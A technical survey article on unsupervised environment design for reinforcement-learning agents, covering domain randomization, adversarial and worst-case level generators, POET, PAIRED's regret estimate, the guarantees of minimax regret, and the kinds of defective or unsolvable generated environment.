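# Unsupervised environment design and adversarial environment generators for testing learned agents

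## Agents, levels and the ways a generated environment can be useless

Unsupervised environment design is a branch of machine learning in which a program generates an agent's training environments and chooses them based on how the agent performs. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) named and formally defined the field. The paper was motivated by the difficulty of specifying training environments by hand. For example, a developer who trains a robot in simulation to pick objects out of a warehouse bin cannot list every way the objects might lie or assign each a sensible probability. The developer can more easily state what can vary and let a generator choose. Related methods search for environments in which a finished agent fails, so that its developers learn of the failure before its users do. Both kinds of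 method can go wrong when the generator is rewarded for the agent's failures, because it can earn that reward by building environments in which no agent could succeed.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the agents discussed here learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, which may be zero. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Dennis and colleagues set γ to 0.995 in their maze experiments, so a reward 200 steps away counts about 37% as much as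 an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

Many algorithms also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the return the agent will collect from its present situation if it keeps to its current policy. Returns vary a good deal between episodes. Comparing them with this prediction gives training a less noisy signal (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). The estimate can be wrong, which matters for environment design because several methods use it to choose the agent's next environments.

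Agents rarely observe their whole environment. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, the agent sees only its own heading and a 5×5 patch of a 15×15 grid. Places that call for different actions can look identical, so a good policy needs memory. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a policy as a rule that chooses actions based on the whole history of observations and actions.

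### Levels and the underspecified environment

An underspecified environment has free parameters, and each setting of them gives one level: a single maze, say, with its walls, start and goal fixed. Dennis and colleagues formalise this as an underspecified partially observable Markov decision process, or UPOMDP. It consists of eight parts, $\langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$, which in a maze have these meanings:

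- $A$ is the set of actions, such as turning or stepping forward.
- $O$ is the set of observations, here the small patches of grid and the headings.
- $\Theta$ is the set of free parameters: the positions of walls, start and goal.
- $S$ is the set of states, meaning complete situations, including whatever the agent cannot see.
- $\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$ is the transition function. It takes a state, an action and the parameters, and returns a probability for each possible next state.
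- $\mathcal{I}: S \to O$ is the observation function, which determines what the agent sees in each state.
- $\mathcal{R}: S \to \mathbb{R}$ is the reward function.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Without Θ, this is the standard model of a partially observed task, the POMDP. Choosing one setting θ from Θ turns the underspecified environment $\mathcal{M}$ into an ordinary POMDP, $\mathcal{M}_\theta$, which the literature calls a level. The original definition also lets the parameters change during an episode, as when a generator applies extra forces to a simulated robot at every step. In the maze work, the generator finishes the maze before the agent starts to move.

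Even a small underspecified environment has too many levels to try them all. The grid has 169 usable tiles, and the generator places a start, a goal and up to 50 walls on them, which allows more than $10^{47}$ different mazes. The term "level" also applies beyond mazes, for example to a web shop with a database and an order to place, or a code repository with a bug to fix and tests that check the fix.

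### The loop and the definition of regret

Training starts from a random policy. The generator proposes levels, the agent plays them, and the learning algorithm updates the policy. The generator then proposes new levels based on the updated policy, and the cycle repeats until the policy stops changing or the computing budget runs out. Dennis and colleagues then test the policy on hand-designed mazes that were not used in training. Many papers call the generator the teacher and the agent the student.

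What separates one method from another is mainly the score that the generator maximises. If every level scores the same, the generator samples at random, which is domain randomization. If a level scores higher the lower the agent's return, the result is a worst-case generator. A third option is regret, the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets there:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)$$

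Here $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is an optimal policy for that level.

Four mazes illustrate this. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discounting or bonus for speed. (The mazes of Dennis and colleagues give a higher reward for a quicker route.) The agent always solves the first maze, an open room. It solves the second, a corridor, half the time. It never solves the third, a long maze that a better agent always solves. In the fourth, walls enclose the goal, so no agent can reach it.

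| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Walled-off maze | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case generator scores the long maze and the walled-off one equally, because the agent's return is 0 on both. Regret is high on the long maze and zero on the walled-off one, but it is also zero in the open room. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines "mastering" an environment as eliminating regret on it, so by that definition the agent has mastered the walled-off maze even though it can never reach the goal. This is harmless for a generator that seeks high regret, because it avoids both the walled-off maze and the open room.

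In practice, the column of best achievable returns is hard to fill in. A shortest-path program can do it for a small maze, but in complex environments, as *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes, nobody has the optimal policy, so working methods use substitutes. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues proposed along with the framework, uses a second learning agent as the benchmark.

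### Training on a level and testing with it

A training level has to improve the policy. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. In the walled-off maze that return is always 0, so the update is always 0. The same is true of the long maze until the agent first reaches the goal. The long maze's regret of 1 shows that there is something to learn, but not whether this agent can learn it yet. The corridor is the better training level for now because the agent sometimes succeeds there and sometimes fails. A score called learnability, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time, would rank the corridor first.

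In testing, the policy stays frozen, and the agent's developers learn from the results. Samvelyan's thesis covers training and testing in separate chapters, first training agents on generated levels and later looking for weaknesses in an already trained football-playing agent. A test level is useful if it reveals an avoidable failure, meaning one where another policy would have succeeded. By that standard, the long maze is the best of the four, although it was poor for training. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set a stricter condition for tests of AI agents, that a task is valid if an agent can solve it when, and only when, it has the capability the task is meant to measure.

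Self-driving researchers asked early on whether crashes were avoidable, because a simulator can produce any number of them. *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) criticized earlier methods for treating any collision or near collision as a useful find, even when the vehicle had no way to avoid it. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, describes a search that counted every collision as critical, although inspection showed that the pedestrian was responsible for some of them. UN Regulation 157 (2021), which covers automated driving on motorways, makes a similar distinction, stating that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

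The regulation defines preventability using models of a human driver who, faced with danger, either does nothing or brakes fully. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compares these with a model of a defensive driver who slows down gently in anticipation, and finds that anticipation considerably reduces the number of unpreventable scenarios. So more failures count as avoidable when the reference driver is more skilled. Exact regret uses the strongest possible reference, which is the best policy on the level. Any practical test uses a weaker one and will excuse some failures that a better policy could have avoided.

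The choice of reference strongly affects how successful a failure search appears. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, used two language models to write traffic scenarios for a simulated car, and about 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision. They counted a collision as avoidable if, at one or more sampled instants in the last two seconds, the car had at least five metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance. They computed stopping distance as $v^2/(2a) + 1.5$ metres, where v is speed and a is an assumed braking rate of 6.5 m/s², which gives about 32 metres at 20 metres per second. On average, 60% of the collisions counted as avoidable, but the figure was 40% under one speed policy for the tested car and 80% under the other. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the measure weak evidence of a correctable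 fault. A large share of the crashes failed the test even though it is lenient, requiring only a single instant with enough room.

### Five kinds of degenerate environment

A degenerate environment is a level that is useless for training or testing. A level can be degenerate in five ways, which require different remedies.

No policy can succeed in an unsolvable level. The clearest example is a maze with its goal walled off. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) generate the agent's instructions as well as its surroundings, which creates other ways for a level to be unsolvable. The agent may be told to open a red door in a level that has no doors. Restricting instructions to objects that are present prevents this, but the key to a locked door may still be out of reach. They point out that guaranteeing solvability may require solving the level while generating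 it.

A level is trivial if the agent already solves it every time, as it does the open room. Such levels can confirm that the agent has kept an old skill, but they don't reveal or correct any failures. Whether a level is trivial depends on the agent as well as the level, so the corridor will become trivial once the agent has learned it.

A defective level has a bug, typically in the reward or the success check, so that the score no longer reflects what the agent did. Some bugs give bad work a passing score. Zhu and colleagues examined τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, whose airline section includes requests that the agent ought to refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on the language model GPT-4o passed 35%. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a later version called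 τ-Bench Verified corrected dozens of invalid tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a broken environment can still produce a learning curve that looks like progress if the reward leaks information about the future.

Other bugs make good work fail. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. The figure covers only hard tasks, so it is weak evidence about the benchmark as a whole, but hard tasks are the ones a search for failures ends up selecting.

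Generated environments are especially prone to such faults. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 small websites with tasks to carry out on them. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, including broken links, contradictory records and missing buttons. An automatic repair procedure raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers audited their training environments before a reinforcement-learning run but still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. One environment had left the correct fix readable in a repository's history, and another contained problems with empty statements.

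A few defective levels can spoil a search for failures. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 levels, of which 50 have a bug that makes success impossible, and the agent fails on 5% of the sound ones. The search returns about 98 failures, and about half of them are due to bugs. If the agent improves until it fails on only 1% of the sound levels, bugs account for about five in six failures. The share is much lower where people built the tasks and agents still fail often. For example, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks such as searches that ran into dead search engines.

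A level can also be sound and solvable but leave the agent nothing more to learn. Beukman and colleagues give the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but require opposite turns. The correct turn earns 1 and the wrong one −1. A policy made for either maze alone would score 1 there, but an agent that cannot tell them apart can do no better across the pair than guess, for an average of 0. Its regret is therefore 1 on each maze, and this regret is irreducible because further training can lower it on one maze only by raising it on the other. Such a level is also a poor test, since the only policies that avoid failure are those that happen to suit that maze, and they fail in its twin.

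The last kind of useless environment is one that is irrelevant to how the agent will be used. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* argues that a valid task must be solvable and must also exercise the workflow that people in the profession really follow. In the warehouse example, a generator that controls the position of every object could balance forty of them in a tower that no warehouse would contain. A better robot might well dismantle the tower, so the regret is genuine, and neither the level nor the agent's score shows that the tower is irrelevant. Ruling it out requires knowledge of the place where the robot will work.

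## Random and worst-case environments, to 2020

Before Dennis and colleagues proposed regret as an objective in 2020, most generators either ignored how well the agent was doing or tried only to lower its score. Neither approach singles out levels that the current agent fails but a better one would solve. POET, a 2019 method, came closer by testing new levels on its current agents and discarding levels that looked too easy or too hard.

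### Domain randomization

In domain randomization, the developer sets a range for each free parameter, and a program draws new values from those ranges, usually at the start of each episode. The agent trains for the highest average return over the draws:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p}\left[U_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

Here p is the distribution the developer chose. It stays fixed, so the agent's results do not affect which levels come next.

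Roboticists adopted the technique because simulators never quite match real machines. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to an image model that locates objects on a table. For every training image, their program randomized the textures, lights and distracting objects, and slightly changed the camera position. They hypothesized that, with enough variety, the real world would look to the model like one more variation. Trained only on simulated images, the model located real objects with an average error of about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation.

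In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) used randomized simulations to train a policy for a five-fingered robot hand that turns a block to a series of target orientations. In each simulated episode, they multiplied friction by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and masses by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, among other changes. On the real hand, the resulting policy achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row over ten trials, while a policy trained without any randomization achieved 0. Reaching the same performance in simulation took about 100 years of simulated experience with randomization and about 3 years without it.

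Randomization prepares an agent only for what its developers thought to vary. For example, the block's edge sometimes caught in a screw hole on the real hand that the simulated hand didn't have. The widths of the ranges over which parameters are randomized matter too. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that developers usually calibrate the simulator against the real system first, so that the ranges surround realistic values. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.20 m/s with the chosen ranges, 0.35 m/s with narrower ones and 0.27 m/s with wider ones. Wide ranges can hurt performance because the policy learns to be cautious even under ordinary conditions.

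Hand-set ranges also go out of date. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) reran the 2018 policy on their modified hand, and its mean fell from 18.8 rotations to 4.0. A new policy trained with the old ranges averaged 2.7. They then used automatic domain randomization, which starts from a single calibrated simulation and widens the ranges as the agent improves. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its range and measures the agent's success there. The range grows by a fixed step if average success is above an upper threshold and shrinks if it is below a lower one. With the same training time as the policy that averaged 2.7, this method averaged 13.3, and a longer, larger run averaged 32.0. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the differences are large. Because the ranges respond to the agent, this is not domain randomization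 in the strict sense.

Fixed randomization ranges are still used. *SwingBot* (2026), which trains a humanoid robot to swing from bars, describes domain randomization as key to transferring its policy to the real robot.

Mazes are harder to cover by random sampling than friction values. Any draw from a sensible friction range gives a usable surface, but a maze depends on many walls being in the right places at once. In Four Rooms, for example, a simple test level, a cross of walls divides the grid into four connected rooms. On the 13×13 usable tiles of the mazes described earlier, the cross consists of 21 wall tiles and 4 doorways. If a program places 50 walls on distinct tiles at random, the chance that they fill those 21 tiles is about 2 in 10 trillion. Letting each doorway sit anywhere along its arm of the cross raises the chance to only about 1 in 4 billion.

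A typical random level is therefore an open space with scattered obstacles. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show an agent trained on such levels failing to find the goal in Four Rooms, because it has not learned to walk around walls. More training would help little, since the generator would keep producing the same kind of level.

### Worst-case generators

A worst-case generator looks for the levels on which the current agent does worst, while the agent trains to do as well as it can on them:

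$$\max_\pi \min_\theta \; U_\theta(\pi)$$

The idea comes from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is wrong. One of its methods, H-infinity control, treats disturbances as if an opponent had chosen them to do the most damage. Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya brought this approach into reinforcement learning in the early 2000s. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep neural networks.

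Pinto and colleagues reasoned that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts as an additional push against the robot's feet. They therefore trained a second policy, the adversary, to push on chosen points of a simulated robot at every time step. Its reward was the negative of the agent's. Training alternated between improving the agent against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed agent. When a cart was moving fast with a pole balanced upright on it, the adversary learned to push the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further or let the pole fall.

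They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. Policies trained against the adversary performed better than ordinary ones when the robot's mass or the friction changed at test time. They also earned a higher average reward on four walking and swimming tasks without an adversary. But the best policy trained against the adversary beat the best ordinary policy on only two of the five tasks. It tied on one and scored slightly lower on the other two.

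These results depended on an adversary too weak to make the task impossible. Without such a limit, the long maze and the walled-off one earn the generator the same reward only while the agent fails both. If the agent learns to solve the long maze, its return there rises to 1 and the generator loses its reward, but the return in the walled-off maze stays at 0 whatever the agent learns. Continued training therefore pushes the generator toward unsolvable levels, which give the agent nothing to learn from. If the same generator were used for testing, it would find failures without showing which ones the agent could have avoided.

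### Limiting the adversary by hand

The usual remedy is to cap what the adversary can do. Pinto and colleagues limited the size of its forces. *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) and *LiRA* (2024) likewise fix a maximum disturbance. With a cap of zero, the method reduces to ordinary training. As the cap rises, the agent trains on a smaller and worse share of possible conditions, and training becomes unstable. If the cap is high enough, the adversary can always prevent the agent from completing the task.

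The right value lies between these extremes, and developers must find it by trial and error for each robot and task. A value that suits a skilled agent may overwhelm a beginner. Dennis and colleagues demonstrated the danger with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Over 300 rounds of training, they raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's own to equal strength. They then kept it at that level, and the adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

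Later methods try to limit the adversary without a fixed cap. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) scores disturbances by the ratio of the harm they do to their squared size, so a large disturbance scores well only if it does disproportionate harm.

A cap works best where difficulty rises smoothly with a single quantity such as force. Mazes have no such quantity. Two walls can seal off a goal in a corner of the grid, so a limit on the number of walls would guarantee solvable mazes only if it allowed a single wall, and a generator with one wall could not build the long maze.

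### POET

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) replaced the cap on the generator with a check on each level. In their experiments, a two-legged robot walks from left to right over a two-dimensional obstacle course. The course's parameters set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. The robot earns points mainly for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

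POET keeps a population of up to 20 courses, each paired with its own agent, and begins with flat ground and an untrained agent. Every agent trains on its own course. At intervals, POET creates new courses as follows:

1. It selects as parents the courses whose agents score at least 200.
2. It copies the parents and randomly changes some of their obstacle parameters by small steps, producing up to 512 children. Each child receives a copy of its parent's agent.
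3. It runs that agent on the child course and keeps the child only if the score is between 50 and 300.
4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty, measured as the average distance between a child's parameters and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
5. Going down the ranking, it tries all the current agents on each child, both as they are and after one training step there, and gives the child the best of them. It then checks the score again, in case a better agent has shown the course to be too easy.
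6. It admits a limited number of children and removes the oldest courses if the population has grown too large.

POET also tests agents on one another's courses throughout the run, and an agent that beats a course's current agent replaces it. In one example, an agent learned to cross flat ground in a crouch. A copy of it moved to a child course with small stumps, where it had to learn to stand up and jump. When POET moved this copy back to the flat course, it replaced the original agent and, after further training, scored 349. The original agent reached 309 with the same amount of training. About half of all such replacement attempts succeeded.

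A course can meet the lower limit of 50 and still be unsolvable, since a robot could earn 50 points before reaching a gap that no robot could jump. However, such a course would produce no children unless its agent reached 200, and it would eventually leave the population. The check also relies on partial credit for distance. The four example mazes give none, so no score band could separate the long maze from the walled-off one while the agent fails both. Dennis and colleagues object that people must choose the thresholds by hand and that generating and discarding so many courses wastes computation. The three main runs each took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

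Wang and colleagues then asked whether simpler training could solve the courses that POET had created and solved. They trained new agents directly on three hard courses, five times each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below 230, because the agents learned to stop in front of the obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. In a second comparison, they started the agent on flat ground and made the course harder in steps until it matched the target, using as much training as POET had used to get there. This often worked on the easiest group of targets but fell well short on the two harder groups. POET itself solved no courses in the hardest group when they switched off transfers between courses.

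These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because every target was a course it had already solved. They do not show that POET could reach a target chosen in advance. Each agent is also a specialist on its own course, and Wang and colleagues did not measure how well it would walk on new ones. Solved courses are still useful for testing, because the paired agent's success shows that the course can be completed, so if another agent with the same body fails there, its failure was avoidable.

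### Three decision rules

Each way of choosing levels implies a rule for choosing a policy when nobody knows which level will come up. Dennis and colleagues trace three such rules to classical decision theory:

- Insufficient reason, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats all levels as equally likely and picks the policy with the highest average return. Uniform domain randomization follows this rule.
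- Maximin, proposed by Abraham Wald, picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. Worst-case generators follow it.
- Minimax regret, proposed by Leonard Savage, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The rules lead to different choices in the following table, which combines ideas from two examples by Dennis and colleagues. An agent must choose one of three policies before learning which of four mazes it will enter. Wandering without reaching the goal incurs a penalty of 0.1. Taking shortcuts is quick in mazes A and B but fails in C. Following the wall is slower but succeeds whenever the goal is reachable.

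| Policy | Maze A | Maze B | Maze C | Walled-off maze | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| Take shortcuts | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | **0.45** | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Follow the wall | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.425 | −0.1 | **0.4** |

Insufficient reason selects the shortcuts, maximin selects standing still, and minimax regret selects following the wall. Maximin selects standing still only because one maze is unsolvable. Without that maze, it would also select following the wall, whose lowest return would then be 0.6. The choice under insufficient reason depends on how many levels of each kind the designer includes, and removing maze B would change it to following the wall.

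Minimax regret also has a weakness, because its choice depends on which other policies are possible. Suppose a fourth policy earned 2 in maze A and −0.1 everywhere else. None of the three rules would select it, but it would raise the largest regret to 1.4 for following the wall and only to 1 for the shortcuts, so the minimax regret choice would change from following the wall to the shortcuts.

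## PAIRED: scoring environments by regret, 2020 to 2023

PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) estimates regret by using a second agent's return in place of the unknown best return on a level. The second agent learns alongside the first. If it succeeds where the first fails, the failure was avoidable. The score is zero when both fail, whether the level is impossible or just too hard for them.

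### Three learners and one score

Dennis and colleagues train three policies together. The protagonist is the agent they want to end up with. The antagonist is a second agent with the same observations, actions and type of neural network. The generator, which they call the adversary, builds the levels. A round of training runs as follows:

1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play it several times, separately.
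3. A program subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's. The difference is the estimate of regret.
4. The learning algorithm updates all three policies. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The generator therefore gets the most reward on levels where the antagonist does well and the protagonist does badly. It gets no reward for an unsolvable maze, because both agents get the same return there.

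The estimate compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) \approx \max_{\tau^A} U_\theta(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U_\theta(\tau^P)\right]$$

Here $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are single attempts by the antagonist and the protagonist. Suppose each plays a maze four times. The antagonist scores 0, 0, 0.8 and 0, and the protagonist scores 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. The estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, or 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The difference between the two averages would be only 0.1. Dennis and colleagues found that using the maximum made the estimate less noisy and rewarded the generator more accurately for difficult but solvable levels.

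In a maze, the same moves always lead to the same place, so a single success proves that a route exists. When the outcome depends partly on chance, the maximum can overstate regret. If a level's goal opens in half of all episodes, whatever the agent does, no policy can average more than 0.5, so an agent that averages 0.5 has no regret. But in four attempts the antagonist will succeed at least once about 94% of the time, and the regret estimate will average about 0.44. A generator could collect that reward indefinitely by producing levels that depend on luck.

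The regret estimate can be used to train only the generator. Dennis and colleagues also tried this, training both agents on the environment's ordinary reward, and the agents learned to solve longer mazes than when they were trained on regret. This may be because regret depends on the other agent's score, which varies for reasons an agent cannot observe. The agents they tested on new mazes, however, were trained on regret.

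### Building a maze one object at a time

The maze generator chooses one of the 169 usable tiles at each step. It places the agent first, then the goal, and then uses 50 more steps to place walls. Choosing an occupied tile for a wall has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls. At each step the generator observes the whole grid, the step number and a list of 50 random numbers, which allow it to build a different maze each time. It receives no reward until the maze is complete and both agents have played it.

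Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that visited all 169 tiles in order and placed the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. Agents trained with this version learned to solve mazes whose shortest path averaged about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the version they kept. They suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents would then fail almost everywhere, nearly every score would be zero, and the generator would have no signal to learn from. Regret gives no reward for impossible levels, but it can steer the generator away from them only if the generator sometimes produces a solvable one.

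### Why a speed bonus favours easy levels

An agent that reaches the goal in these mazes earns $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken}/\text{step limit})$. With a limit of 250 steps, a perfect antagonist earns about 0.93 when the goal is 20 steps away and 0.28 when it is 200 steps away. If the protagonist fails in both mazes, its regret equals those rewards, so the generator earns more from the maze with the closer goal. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the regret there falls, and the generator has to find a harder one to keep earning reward.

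Jaques and Dennis use this argument to explain why PAIRED should produce a curriculum, a sequence of levels that starts easy and gets harder. They assume a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that scores zero everywhere, but in real training the antagonist starts as unskilled as the protagonist. The generator is rewarded only for levels that the antagonist has learned and the protagonist has not, and these need not be the easiest levels the protagonist fails.

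Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens without the bonus. If every level is solvable and an agent earns 1 for success regardless of speed, the best achievable return is 1 on every level. Maximising regret is then the same as minimising the protagonist's return, so the regret-seeking generator becomes a worst-case generator. In their example, the agent steps forward or back along a chain of states and is rewarded only at the far end. The chance of reaching the end by random exploration shrinks exponentially as the chain grows, so the generator makes the chain as long as it can and the agent learns nothing.

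That behaviour is bad for training but acceptable for testing. If every level is solvable, every failure is avoidable, and a search for the lowest return finds the levels the agent handles worst. A speed bonus reverses the order, so that regret ranks failure in a 20-step maze above failure in a 200-step one. A developer may want to see the 20-step failure first. But a finished agent no longer learns, so its regret there never falls, and nothing pushes the generator towards other failures.

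### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Dennis and colleagues prove two main results about minimax regret. The first concerns tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Let successful returns lie between $S_{min}$ and $S_{max}$ and failing returns between $F_{min}$ and $F_{max}$, with a gap $C = S_{min} - F_{max}$ greater than zero. The theorem has two further assumptions:

- Returns vary by less than C among successes, and by less than C among failures.
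- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Under these conditions, any minimax regret policy also succeeds wherever success is possible. The policy in the second assumption succeeds on every solvable level, so another policy could beat it there by at most the spread among successes, which is less than C. On an unsolvable level every policy fails, and the spread among failures is also less than C, so this policy's largest regret is below C. A policy that fails on any solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it cannot be a minimax regret policy.

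Choosing by average return offers no such protection. In one of their examples, a policy earns 75 on all five levels, which counts as success. Each of five rival policies earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. The rivals average 80, so one of them would be chosen even though it fails on one level in five.

The reward in the paper's own mazes breaks the first assumption. A success earns anywhere from 0.1, at the step limit, to nearly 1, while a failure earns 0. Successes can therefore differ by about 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. For the theorem to apply to this kind of reward, the speed bonus would have to make up less than half of the full reward. Giving up on a maze whose only route takes all 250 steps produces a regret of just 0.1, which is less than the regret from dawdling in many short mazes. Minimax regret could therefore favour an agent that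 is quick in short mazes and fails in the longest ones.

The second assumption is also demanding, because an agent that sees only a small patch of the maze may have to explore, and there may be no single policy that can find every reachable goal in time.

The other theorem connects PAIRED's training game to minimax regret. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. If the three learners are in such an equilibrium, and the generator and antagonist could not gain even by changing their policies together, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy. The proof treats the generator and antagonist as one player whose gains are exactly the protagonist's losses, so a standard result about two-player games applies.

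The condition about changing together is essential. Suppose both agents solve the open room and fail the long maze, and the generator always builds the open room, so the regret estimate is zero. The generator cannot gain by switching to the long maze, since the antagonist fails there, and the antagonist cannot gain by learning the long maze, since the generator never builds it. This is a Nash equilibrium, yet the protagonist has a regret of 1 on the long maze. The generator and antagonist would gain 1 if they changed together.

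Without that condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. This is true in the example because both agents fail the long maze.

Training does not guarantee the equilibrium or the coordination. When several policies learn at once by gradient methods, each one's task changes as the others improve, and the process may never settle. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) extend the theory to other methods in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, and they likewise stress that their guarantees hold at equilibrium but do not ensure that training will reach one.

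### Results in mazes and on a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a worst-case generator that had the same design but no antagonist. They trained each method five times and gave each trained agent ten attempts at every test maze. The two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze, require long detours.

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
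| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case generator | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's advantage is clear, but its agents still failed in most attempts, and the comparison used only five training runs per method. The test mazes were also not entirely independent of the design process, because Dennis and colleagues chose the training settings for this comparison using other hand-designed mazes, including a different labyrinth. They did the same for the worst-case generator, so this choice should not have favoured PAIRED over it.

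PAIRED was the only method whose generator kept building mazes with longer solvable routes during training. Domain randomization produced the same kind of maze throughout, and agents trained on worst-case mazes solved routes about as long as those solved by agents trained with randomization. Populations of worst-case generators and agents, used as a stand-in for POET, gave similar results. The stand-in lacked POET's upper and lower score limits, so this comparison is weak evidence about POET itself.

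The full-strength worst-case generator drove the one-legged hopping robot's reward to zero. PAIRED's generator, with the same strength, also lowered the reward but kept the task feasible. It applied extra torque to the joints at every time step, and both agents received the same torques. When Dennis and colleagues later varied the robot's mass and the friction, the policy trained with PAIRED performed better than the one trained against the worst-case generator.

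### Failures that both agents share

PAIRED's protection against unsolvable levels depends on the antagonist's skill. The table compares exact regret with PAIRED's score under two possible antagonists on the four example mazes, with no speed bonus. Both always solve the open room and the corridor, but only the stronger antagonist solves the long maze.

| Maze | Protagonist's return | Exact regret | Score with weaker antagonist | Score with stronger antagonist |
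|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long maze | 0 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| Walled-off maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the weaker antagonist, the long maze scores the same as the walled-off one, and the generator concentrates on the corridor. This does little harm to training, but it is a serious fault in a search for failures, because the search would miss the protagonist's worst avoidable failure.

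PAIRED is therefore more likely to miss an avoidable failure than to report a false one. In an environment without chance, a high score is good evidence of an avoidable failure, because the antagonist has shown that the level can be solved. A score of zero could mean that the protagonist has mastered the level, that nobody can solve it, or that both agents lack the same skill. The agents are likely to share weaknesses because they have the same design, learning algorithm and training levels.

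Gur and colleagues point out that the problem also stops the generator from learning. If both agents fail on every level it builds, every score is zero, so it gets no signal that easier levels would score higher. They add that an antagonist that stops improving limits the protagonist, which then only has to match it.
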